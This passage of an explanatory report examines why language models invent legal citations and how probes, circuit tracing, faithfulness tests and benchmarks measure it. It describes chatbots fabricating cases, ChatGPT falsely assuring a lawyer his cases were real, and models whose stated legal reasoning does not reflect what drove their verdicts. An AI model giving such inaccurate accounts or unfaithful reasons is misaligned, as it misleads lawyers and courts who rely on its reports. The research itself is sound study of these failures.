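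Researchers already have material for a more realistic test of the features. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a collection of 172 real trade-secret cases that legal experts had labelled with the same factors. Zhang and Ashley propose running their existing classifiers, without refitting them, on the full texts of judicial opinions. In those texts, several factors occur together, the parties dispute the facts, and the wording was not designed to repeat the same phrase whenever a company leaves its files unprotected.

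## Circuits and probes that signal an invented citation

Zhang and Ashley looked for signals of what a passage is about, but a signal that the model is making something up would be more useful to a lawyer who wants to avoid another *Mata*. Researchers have traced part of the mechanism that lets a chatbot invent an answer, and others have built probes that flag made-up content while the model is still writing.

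### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one test, they used a name unfamiliar to the model, Michael Batkin. When they typed only the beginning of a sentence about which sport he plays, the model continued it with "Pickleball". The name of a sport nearly always follows such words, so a guess is the most likely continuation. When they asked the same question in a chat, the model produced an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

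Training the model as a chatbot had therefore added something that blocks the guess. Lindsey and colleagues traced it through the model's features:

1. Any question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. They are on by default, whatever the question.
2. Any name activates "unknown name" features, apparently also by default, and these add to the push.
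3. If the name is familiar, like that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate general "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The general features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The third step is the weak point, because a name can be familiar even if the model has no answer to the question. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined to name a paper. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, but none of the "known answer"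 features was active for Batson.

The paper that the model attributed to Karpathy was real, but he didn't write it. Once the refusal is off, the model can just as easily invent a title. In law, a question about a well-known judge or company could similarly lead the model to cite a decision the judge never wrote or a lawsuit the company never faced.

### What happened when researchers changed the features

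Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the features, a step Zhang and Ashley had left for later work. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". When they suppressed them strongly enough during the Karpathy question, the model refused to answer. This is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour.

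However, activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two families of open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, one sparse autoencoder feature was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones. The feature for unknown entities was active for "Michael Joordan" and for an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

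The researchers then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Editing the model's weights so that nothing could write to that feature's direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player.

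They also worked out part of how the feature works. Language models contain attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and some of these heads fetch facts about a name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made those heads attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar.

### How much the diagrams leave out

Lindsey and colleagues read their circuit from an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that the graph describes a replacement model, which researchers train so that millions of features stand in for part of the original model's machinery. For a small test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that left out the easiest ones. Researchers add corrections for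 each prompt they study to make the outputs match exactly, but the replacement may still reach the output in a different way. They therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

The graph also does not explain why attention heads attend to one word and not another. That gap seems to matter here, because Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature works partly by changing what the heads attend to.

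Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even these cover a small fraction of what the model computed. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Each graph explains one token, and a legal citation has perhaps 20 tokens. At two hours a graph, tracing 40 citations would take 1,600 hours, or most of a lawyer's working year. AI assistance could shorten this a great deal, but looking up the 40 cases takes less than an hour.

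### Later work on invented references

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied invented academic references on a much larger scale. They had nine models list a total of about 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. They checked each one against OpenAlex, a public index of research, and used web search for the doubtful ones. Authors' names were wrong most often. When asked for 15 references at a time, the strongest model had an overall accuracy of 8 per cent. The first two references in a list were the most reliable.

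Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes on that model, Qwen2.5-32B, to detect errors in each part of a reference. The probes had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on the part they were trained for, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on any other part, which is close to guessing. A probe for invented authors was almost useless for invented titles. A legal citation also has parts, such as the parties, volume, reporter, page, court and year. If probes for these parts are just as specific, one that catches invented party names may miss a wrong page number.

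From about 1.8 million neurons, the researchers also identified between 30 and 224 for each part of a reference whose activity was associated with errors. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 4.7 per cent. Switching those neurons off instead raised the share to 82.8 per cent, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct authors from 17.5 to 23.7 per cent. But each test covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to only six or seven references. For years and venues, switching off the matching neurons slightly lowered accuracy. The experiment provides stronger evidence that these neurons can cause errors than that switching them off prevents errors.

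Tools that retrieve real documents can still cite them wrongly, and *FACTUM* (2026) links such errors to predictable patterns in the model's internal states.

### Probes that flag inventions as the model writes

Some of the researchers who found the "known" and "unknown" features later built a practical detector for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model produces it and add almost no computation.

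To train the probes, the researchers needed long texts with the invented entities marked. They wrote thousands of prompts that call for detailed answers, including some that ask for citations and some about landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented.

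The labels were far from perfect. A human who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 per cent. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities.

The rule for missing evidence is a particular problem for law because many real decisions, especially unpublished trial court orders, are hard to find with an ordinary web search. The system would label such a decision as invented, and a probe trained on enough of these labels would learn to flag obscure cases whether or not they exist. Landmark cases are easy to find because they are widely written about, but few briefs depend on them alone.

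Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with semantic entropy, a method that has the model answer several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. It doesn't look inside the model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on general factual prompts.

| Method | AUC | Recall with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
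| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The adapters are small sets of extra weights that the researchers train together with the probe. They improve detection but, unlike the linear probe, slightly change the model and so may change its answers.

The probes did about as well on medical questions, which were not in their training data, so they may also work for legal research. Still, Obeso and colleagues consider them too unreliable for high-stakes use. In one experiment, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token scored too high. Reducing inventions meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

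They also point out that many errors falsely connect real entities without inventing any. A probe for invented entities might therefore have missed most of the false quotations in *Noland*, which the brief attributed to real decisions.

### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a model drafts a brief with 40 citations, two of them invented. A detector catches 70 per cent of invented citations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real ones, roughly the rates of the best probe. On average it would sort the citations like this:

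| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented (2) | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Real (38) | 3.8 | 34.2 |

The lawyer gets about five flags, nearly four of them false alarms. If the detector catches each of the two invented cases independently, the chance that it catches both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A lawyer who looked up only the flagged cases and removed the fakes would therefore file at least one invented case 51 per cent of the time.

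Flagging more citations would catch more inventions, but it would also give the lawyer more real cases to check. If the scores for real and invented citations follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 must flag about 43 per cent of the real cases to catch 95 per cent of the invented ones. The lawyer would then look up about 18 of the 40 citations and still have a 10 per cent chance of missing a fake.

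The lawyer could also respond more sensibly by looking up all 40 cases after finding one fake, since one fake is a good reason to distrust the whole draft. With the original settings, the detector catches at least one of the two fakes 91 per cent of the time, and the lawyer would then find the other. That figure would be lower if the two fakes resembled each other, since a detector that missed one would probably miss the other. The rule doesn't help when the brief contains a single fake, which the detector misses 30 per cent of the time.

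*Park v. Kim* requires the lawyer to read all 40 anyway, and a judge is unlikely to call an inquiry reasonable if it misses invented cases half the time.

### Predicting whether a legal answer is wrong

Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, tested whether a model's internal signals can be used to predict if its legal predictions are right. They gave the text of a case to three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and asked for a one-word decision. One task was to predict whether India's Supreme Court accepted or rejected an appeal (the researchers describe these as bail cases), and the other was to predict whether the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. A small neural network then used the model's activations at the first token of the answer to predict whether the answer was right.

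On the Indian appeals, Llama 3.1 8B by itself was right 54.84 per cent of the time, little better than chance because the test cases were split almost evenly. When the system reversed every answer that the detector marked as wrong, accuracy rose to 74.85 per cent. When it withheld those answers instead, 84.52 per cent of the rest were right. But it then answered only 43.44 per cent of the 1,517 appeals, or about 660, and got about 100 of those wrong. It also withheld 34.14 per cent of the answers that had been correct.

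The improvement from reversing answers is hard to interpret. With only two possible answers, a network that predicts whether the model is wrong also predicts the outcome of the case, and this network had trained on about 3,000 appeals with known outcomes. It may have learned to predict how appeals end, using the activations as a summary of the case, without learning much about the model's mistakes. Training the same network to predict outcomes directly would be a good test of this. Santra and colleagues compare their systems only with the unaided models. In the human rights task, always answering "violation" would have been right in 66 per cent of the test cases, more often than any of the three models alone.

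The detector also did worse on the final test cases than its first scores suggested. On held-out cases from the training collection, its AUC was 0.95. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with that AUC would catch 85 per cent of the wrong answers while flagging about 10 per cent of the right ones. On the final test cases, it caught 85 per cent of the wrong answers but flagged 34 per cent of the right ones. The training collection contained many more rejected appeals than accepted ones, while the test cases were balanced, which may explain some of the drop.

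The version that withholds answers would be more useful to a lawyer because it sends difficult cases back to a person, whereas a reversed prediction comes with no legal reason for the new result. Someone who received one of the 660 answers would still need to know that about one in six was wrong, and could not tell from the answer itself whether it was one of them.

### Familiar cases, real cases and good law

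Ferrando and colleagues took all their players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, so even the "unknown" entities were real. The models could not recall facts about them. The feature separates what a model can recall from what it can't, which is different from separating real cases from invented ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which also used Wikidata, gives a similar conclusion in its subtitle, "Internal States Mainly Reflect Knowledge Recall Rather Than Truthfulness".

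For a lawyer, the difference matters in both directions.

| Citation | Familiar to the model? | Safe to cite? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case against a well-known airline | Possibly | No |
| *Chevron v. NRDC*, cited as current law | Yes | No |
| A famous case, cited for a point it does not contain | Yes | No |
| A trial judge's order from last month | No | Possibly |

*Chevron* was among the most cited decisions in American administrative law until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Few case names would be more familiar to a model trained mostly on older text. Nobody has traced what happened inside ChatGPT when it invented *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and attributed it to the Eleventh Circuit, but both the airline and the court are real.

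Obeso and colleagues trained probes on whether web searches supported an entity. The probes may pick up more than familiarity, because they also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which involve no obscure names. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, which suggests that familiarity does matter. Obeso and colleagues think larger models may write true things that a smaller detector model lacks the knowledge to confirm. A detector with this weakness would raise false alarms on the obscure but real authorities that a good researcher finds.

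### Why a probe still needs testing

You can't tell from a probe's weights how often it is wrong. Obeso and colleagues measured the error rate by comparing the probe's flags with labels obtained by searching the web. The case for trusting the probe therefore rests on testing it as a tool, and that test depends on thousands of the kind of lookups the probe is supposed to make unnecessary.

A firm that wants to use a probe on Mississippi appeals needs a similar test on legal citations. To measure a recall of about 70 per cent to within 6 or 7 percentage points, it would need about 200 invented citations, and many real but obscure ones to measure false alarms. It would also need a new test for each version of the model.

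Kästner and Crook's argument about untested inputs gives a reason to prefer a detector built on a known cause of invented citations, but no way to predict how well it will work. Chen and colleagues' probes failed when they were moved from authors to titles, while those of Obeso and colleagues carried over from names and dates to mathematics. No existing theory would have let a law firm predict which of these results it would get for case citations.

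The better argument for internal signals is that lawyers have little time to check citations. In the example of 40 citations, a lawyer who opened five at random would have a 24 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. The detector flags about five, and there is a 91 per cent chance that these include at least one fake. A partner with ten minutes to review a draft before a colleague checks it in full would do best to open the flagged citations first.

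The argument is stronger for work that nobody can check in full. A lawyer with 2,000 contract summaries could read a random sample to estimate the error rate, then read the summaries with the highest probe scores. The second group would probably turn up more errors per hour, but the lawyer must leave it out of the estimate because it is not random. The scores would not reveal a missing clause, since a probe can score only the text the model has written.

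But if a better model invented only one citation in 200, about 97 per cent of the same detector's flags would be false alarms, and lawyers would soon stop reading them.

### Who can see the activations

A lawyer who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini sees the model's text but not its activations. The company that runs the model can see them, which is how Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku. Santra and colleagues list this lack of access as a limit of their method, which users of closed models such as GPT-5 may be unable to apply. Most vendors that build legal products on another company's closed model cannot see the activations either. A lawyer could ask the vendor whether the model's developer supplies a warning score, but would have to trust the developer's account of how the score works.

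Anyone can download an open model's weights and, with suitable computers, read its activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which describes the library, reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups have since worked together to repeat and extend the circuit work, and Neuronpedia hosts their results. A law firm could therefore run an open model on its own machines and attach a probe to it without sending clients' documents outside the firm.

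A firm can also run one model's text through a probe built on another model. Obeso and colleagues tested ChatGPT-style answers from each of five open models with probes built on the other four, and the AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was tested on its own model's text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that an outside model could match or beat the model that wrote the text at detecting where an invention begins, even when the outside model was smaller. In principle, a lawyer could paste a draft from a closed model into an open one and check the probe's scores.

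The evidence for this is still thin. Gupta and Buscaldi used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and it was difficult to find exactly where an invention started. One of their detectors had an AUC of about 0.90 on its own model's text, but it marked only 23 per cent of the starting points, and only 54 per cent of its marks were right. The AUC looked good partly because fewer than 3 per cent of the tokens were starting points, which left many ordinary tokens to rank correctly.

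If a probe works equally well on an outside model, its signal reveals little about how the first model produced the citation. The probe measures the second model's response to a finished text, which would be the same if a paralegal had typed the citation. This makes the method more practical for law firms, because they don't need the developer's cooperation. But the method uses a second model to check output and doesn't explain the model that wrote the brief, and the firm would have to measure its error rates.

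## A test of whether models rely on the authority they name

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and on a legal question it usually names a governing statute or case. Lawyers who use a commercial chatbot can read this text, although they cannot see the model's activations. A chain of thought is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that determined the answer. If it were faithful, it would give lawyers much of the information they would get from a mechanistic explanation, in language they already understand.

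A model's stated reasons may not be faithful to how it reached its answer, because it generates them token by token like any other text. ChatGPT generated its assurances to Schwartz that his cases were real in the same way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also notes that users of the leading commercial models see only a summary of the reasoning.

### Changing the law and keeping the facts

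In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested faithfulness by changing the legal authority in a question while keeping the facts the same. In their example, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. The researchers ask a model separately whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. A model that reacts only to the unpleasant facts might find a violation both times, even while naming the right article in each answer.

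The study covered seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts told them to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on and finish with a verdict in a fixed format. Besides human rights cases, the researchers used three other collections:

- For US Supreme Court opinions, they asked whether a case was about criminal procedure, then whether it was about economic activity.
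- For confidentiality agreements, they asked about one contractual obligation, then about an unrelated one.
- In CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test, a model picks which of five holdings fits a gap in a US court decision. Here they replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe".

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers. Their verdicts changed with the authority much less often, in 0 to 21.7 per cent of CaseHOLD questions, 30.0 to 76.7 per cent of human rights and Supreme Court cases, and 43.3 to 50.0 per cent of the agreements. Model size did not consistently predict this rate. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest rate on Supreme Court opinions, but its 40.0 per cent on human rights cases was unremarkable.

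The models could easily name the authority because the question usually contained it, and they tended to repeat it in their first sentence. A lawyer therefore learns almost nothing from seeing the right article in the answer.

Some of the verdicts also changed just because the models were unstable. When the researchers reworded the human rights question without altering its meaning, five models changed their verdicts in 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of cases.

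### When an unchanged verdict is not a fault

Two authorities can lead to the same result. Guards who repeatedly strip-search a prisoner for no reason may violate both Article 3 and Article 8, and a model that answers "violation" under each article would be right both times. Other conduct violates neither article, so the results again match.

In CaseHOLD, the name of the precedent may be unnecessary for choosing a holding. The surrounding text and the five possible holdings stayed the same, so a good lawyer would often choose the same holding whether the case was called *Smith v. Jones* or *Doe v. Roe*. Sadhu and colleagues accept this reading, which makes the lowest figures in the study the least worrying.

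The researchers addressed the first problem by selecting cases in which the correct answers for the two articles differ, for example where the court found a violation of exactly one of them. A model that always answered correctly would therefore change its verdict whenever the article changed.

| Collection | Verdict changed, original sample | Verdict changed, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
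| Human rights cases (Articles 8 and 3) | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| Supreme Court opinions (procedure and economic activity) | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |

The right-hand column is the best evidence in the study, though it is based on only 10 to 12 agreements per model. For the court cases, it covers five of the models.

Even in the human rights pairs, a model that repeats its verdict may have ignored Article 3, or it may have considered Article 3 and misapplied it. One correct answer in each pair is yes and the other is no, so a model that repeats its verdict gets exactly one of them wrong. Averaged over the five models, the verdict changed in about 44 per cent of these pairs. Each of the other 56 per cent contains a mistake, so at least 28 per cent of all the answers were wrong. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have changed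 its verdict half the time. The figures are good evidence that these models were unreliable on such questions, but weaker evidence about why.

Another of the study's comparisons has a similar problem. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the second authority with a placeholder of no legal standing, to see how much any change to the prompt would affect the verdict. In the human rights cases, the placeholder changed two models' verdicts more often than Article 3 did. But "no violation" is a sensible answer about an authority with no legal force. Half of the sampled cases involved a violation of Article 8, so a perfect model giving that answer would have changed its verdict half the time.

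### Reading the verdict as it forms

The researchers also looked inside the models, using a method called the logit lens. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, they calculated what the model would write if it had to give its verdict at that point:

$$P_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{h}_t))$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the list of activations at the end of sentence $t$, and LN rescales it. $W_U$ is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO", and counted a reading only if one probability was at least 1.5 times the other. They placed the model's commitment at the first sentence after which the reading never changed. For example, if the readings for six sentences were unclear, NO, YES, YES, YES and YES, the commitment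 came at the third sentence.

For human rights cases, the researchers needed a cruder method because "violation" and "no violation" are each several tokens long. They counted the words associated with each verdict among the 200 most likely next tokens.

If a model committed to an answer before first naming the authority, that would suggest the citation was an afterthought. Sadhu and colleagues found no such case, but they acknowledge that their method could hardly have found one, because the models usually named the authority in their first sentence and the readings began only at the end of that sentence.

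They also checked whether the models named the authority again after their verdicts had settled. On the human rights cases, the models did so in 20 to 70 per cent of answers. This check counts only mentions, so it would miss any case where a model used an article without repeating its name.

The internal readings therefore add little to what can be learned from whether the verdicts changed. The researchers propose but did not run a causal test, in which they would alter the model's internal representation of Article 8 partway through the reasoning and check whether the verdict changed.

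The samples are also small, with about 30 cases per condition. One model's rate of 31.0 per cent has a 95 per cent interval from 13.8 to 48.3, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The prompts required a citation, so the results may not apply to authorities that a model cites unprompted.

Swapping the authority in a question doesn't require access to the model's activations, so a law firm could run this part of the experiment on a closed model.

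### A newer model and a car accident

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran a similar test on stronger models, using materials other researchers had written for an experiment with 61 US federal judges. In the case, two friends from one state had a car accident in another, and the injured passenger sued the driver. The passenger's pain and suffering and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the court had to decide which state's law applied.

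A Wyoming court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the friends' home state. Changing only the court therefore reverses the correct answer. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions.

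OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each gave the correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges were right 52 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 50 per cent because it chose the friends' home state every time, which was right for South Dakota and wrong for Wyoming. A lawyer in South Dakota would have seen a correct answer, with no sign that the model would have given the same one whatever the governing law.

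GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that its answers depended on the law, and it suggests that the results of Sadhu and colleagues do not apply to the best models. But the experiment covers only one dispute, and the models received both sides' full arguments and the cases cited in them. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's test permits only one answer. If they are right, the judges did better than their score implies. The score measures only outcomes, so it does not establish that every reason in GPT-5's written opinions contributed to them.

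### How explanations affect reviewers

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped a reviewer catch wrong answers, but it could also do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, and finds evidence that it persists with AI.

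In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that the justifications did not help much.

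The researchers then used other language models as judges, which let them test far more answers. Justifications from more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the problem was mostly with the wrong answers. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help. On factual questions, the judges did better when a stronger model had checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The study did not include legal reasoning, but the equivalent of those marked claims for a legal brief would be a log of citation checks.

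In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues found that explanations can help people judge whether an AI's answer is right. They gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with AI answers that were right six times out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 per cent of its mistakes. Those who also saw an AI-written explanation corrected 47.5 per cent, still less than half, and accepted more of the correct answers. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

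The difference may be because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation, but in legal research, a reader who has only the model's account of a case cannot tell whether it is true. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared full source texts, retrieved passages and AI explanations as aids for people checking information that an AI had extracted from documents. The explanations made checking fast but also made people less likely to detect errors.

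Law students did well with explanations tied to the documents. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court on debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Before entering judgment, the court must check that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that recommends an answer on each requirement and quotes the passages that support the answer. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the case file.

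In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. The other students had no AI, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the quotations. But a student could check the quotations without knowing how the model had reached its recommendation.

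Only one of these studies gave its participants a signal from inside a model. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students answered questions about complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Some students saw highlighting based on the model's attention values, a rough measure of how much each word had influenced the model's one-sentence summary. Highlighting alone cut the time students took by about 30 per cent, with no measured loss of quality.

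Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had rated ready to publish, so the students had no bad summaries to catch. They also describe an earlier study in which two legally trained employees checked such summaries. The highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document and increased their trust in the summaries. Both effects are welcome if the summaries are right, but neither study measured whether people missed more errors when the summaries were wrong.

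### A sound argument in a brief

Suppose a model drafts a brief for the prisoner whose letters prison staff read. The draft argues that the facts violate Article 8 and cites three decisions. The lawyer reads the decisions and finds that they are real and support the argument. A researcher then shows that the model would have written "violation" whichever article the question named.

This does not weaken the brief. The judge will decide whether Article 8 covers the facts and whether the three decisions apply. In a US court, the test under Rule 11 is similarly whether existing law warrants the contention. Górski's distinction between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it applies here. The discovery would be a good reason to distrust the model's next draft, but the lawyer has to check that draft anyway.

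The legal system already tolerates unfaithful reasons from people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case and varied the precedent and the defendant's personal characteristics, which were legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. Yet their written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent and disregarded the sympathetic details about the defendant.

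An unfaithful opinion may be unfair to the defendant, who cannot challenge the real reason for the loss on appeal because nobody wrote it down. A brief does not decide the case, so an unfaithful one does not cause this harm.

### Predictions that nobody can check yet

Faithfulness matters more when a lawyer relies on a conclusion that cannot be tested in time. Suppose a company has lost a $2 million case and asks whether to appeal. A tool predicts that the appeal will succeed because the trial judge applied the wrong limitation period. The lawyer can check whether that argument is sound, but may not know for a year whether the prediction was right.

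If the prediction depended on something else, such as the size of the company or the name of the trial judge, the stated reason would mislead the lawyer. Spending more time on the limitation argument might not improve the odds. If a higher court changed the law on limitation periods, the lawyer would not know whether the prediction still held. The real basis might also be one that no lawyer would accept, such as the nationality of a witness.

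The lawyer can run a small version of the swap test by changing the limitation period in the question so that the appeal should fail. If the tool still predicts a win, its prediction probably doesn't depend on the stated reason. The lawyer can also change the judge's name, which should make no difference. One run of each version is not enough, because rewording alone often changed verdicts in the experiment by Sadhu and colleagues. Ten runs of each would be more reliable and take little time.

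A mechanistic explanation might reveal a factor the lawyer had not thought to vary, but it would need the causal test that Sadhu and colleagues left for later.

The prediction could be wrong even if the explanation were faithful, because the tool might rely on the limitation period and still incorrectly predict how three appeal judges will see it. The lawyer would also still have to tell the client that the advice to appeal rested mainly on the tool.

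## Tests of legal AI tools and automatic citation checkers

A lawyer who cannot rely on a model's internal signals or its stated reasons can still check its output and test how often the tool is wrong. These checks and tests also produce errors, so they need the same scrutiny as a probe.

### Commercial research tools

The best-known test of AI research products for lawyers is the 2024 Stanford study that the ABA committee cited in Opinion 512. It found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent. A newer Stanford study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), also measured what the tools left out. The researchers tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the law of all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. One question was whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business.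 The researchers compared the answers with a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling each year. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Half of Westlaw's "yes" answers were wrong, which a lawyer could discover by reading the statutes it cited. The LexisNexis tool missed 71 per cent of the laws, and when it leaves out a state, the lawyer has no citation to check. Westlaw was at a slight disadvantage in the comparison because its tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question.

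Error rates also depend on what the tester counts. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared eight systems that retrieve passages of law and pass them to a language model. They split each answer into claims and checked each one for support. On questions about EU data protection law, the best system combined keyword search with GPT-5. It lacked support for 1.5 per cent of its claims, but its answers averaged 18 claims, and 20 per cent of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A system built on an older model, Mixtral, had three times the error rate per claim but nearly the same rate per answer (21.5 per cent), because its answers were a third as long. A vendor could honestly advertise either rate, but a lawyer who relies on whole answers needs the rate per answer.

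Some of those unsupported claims may be true, since Das and colleagues also counted claims that the reference material neither confirmed nor contradicted.

Tools can also sound certain when they are wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases on Indian contract law, parts of which had changed. Meta AI made high-confidence errors in 31.7 per cent of the cases, often by applying the old rules, and rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. The error rate was 15.0 per cent for Perplexity and 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. ChatGPT's figure is based on only four errors, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 per cent.

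### How often ChatGPT invents a case

The most relevant number for a brief is the share of citations that a model makes up. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) of Princeton University measured this share for eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They collected court filings that contained citations invented by AI, wrote 92 prompts that the filers might have typed, and gave them to every model. One prompt asks for an objection, with supporting cases, to a ruling that denied a woman a waiver of court fees.

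The researchers looked up the models' more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. About 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated, compared with 1.23 per cent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 and 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is too large to put down to chance.

If each citation has an independent 6.57 per cent chance of being fabricated, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one fabrication is

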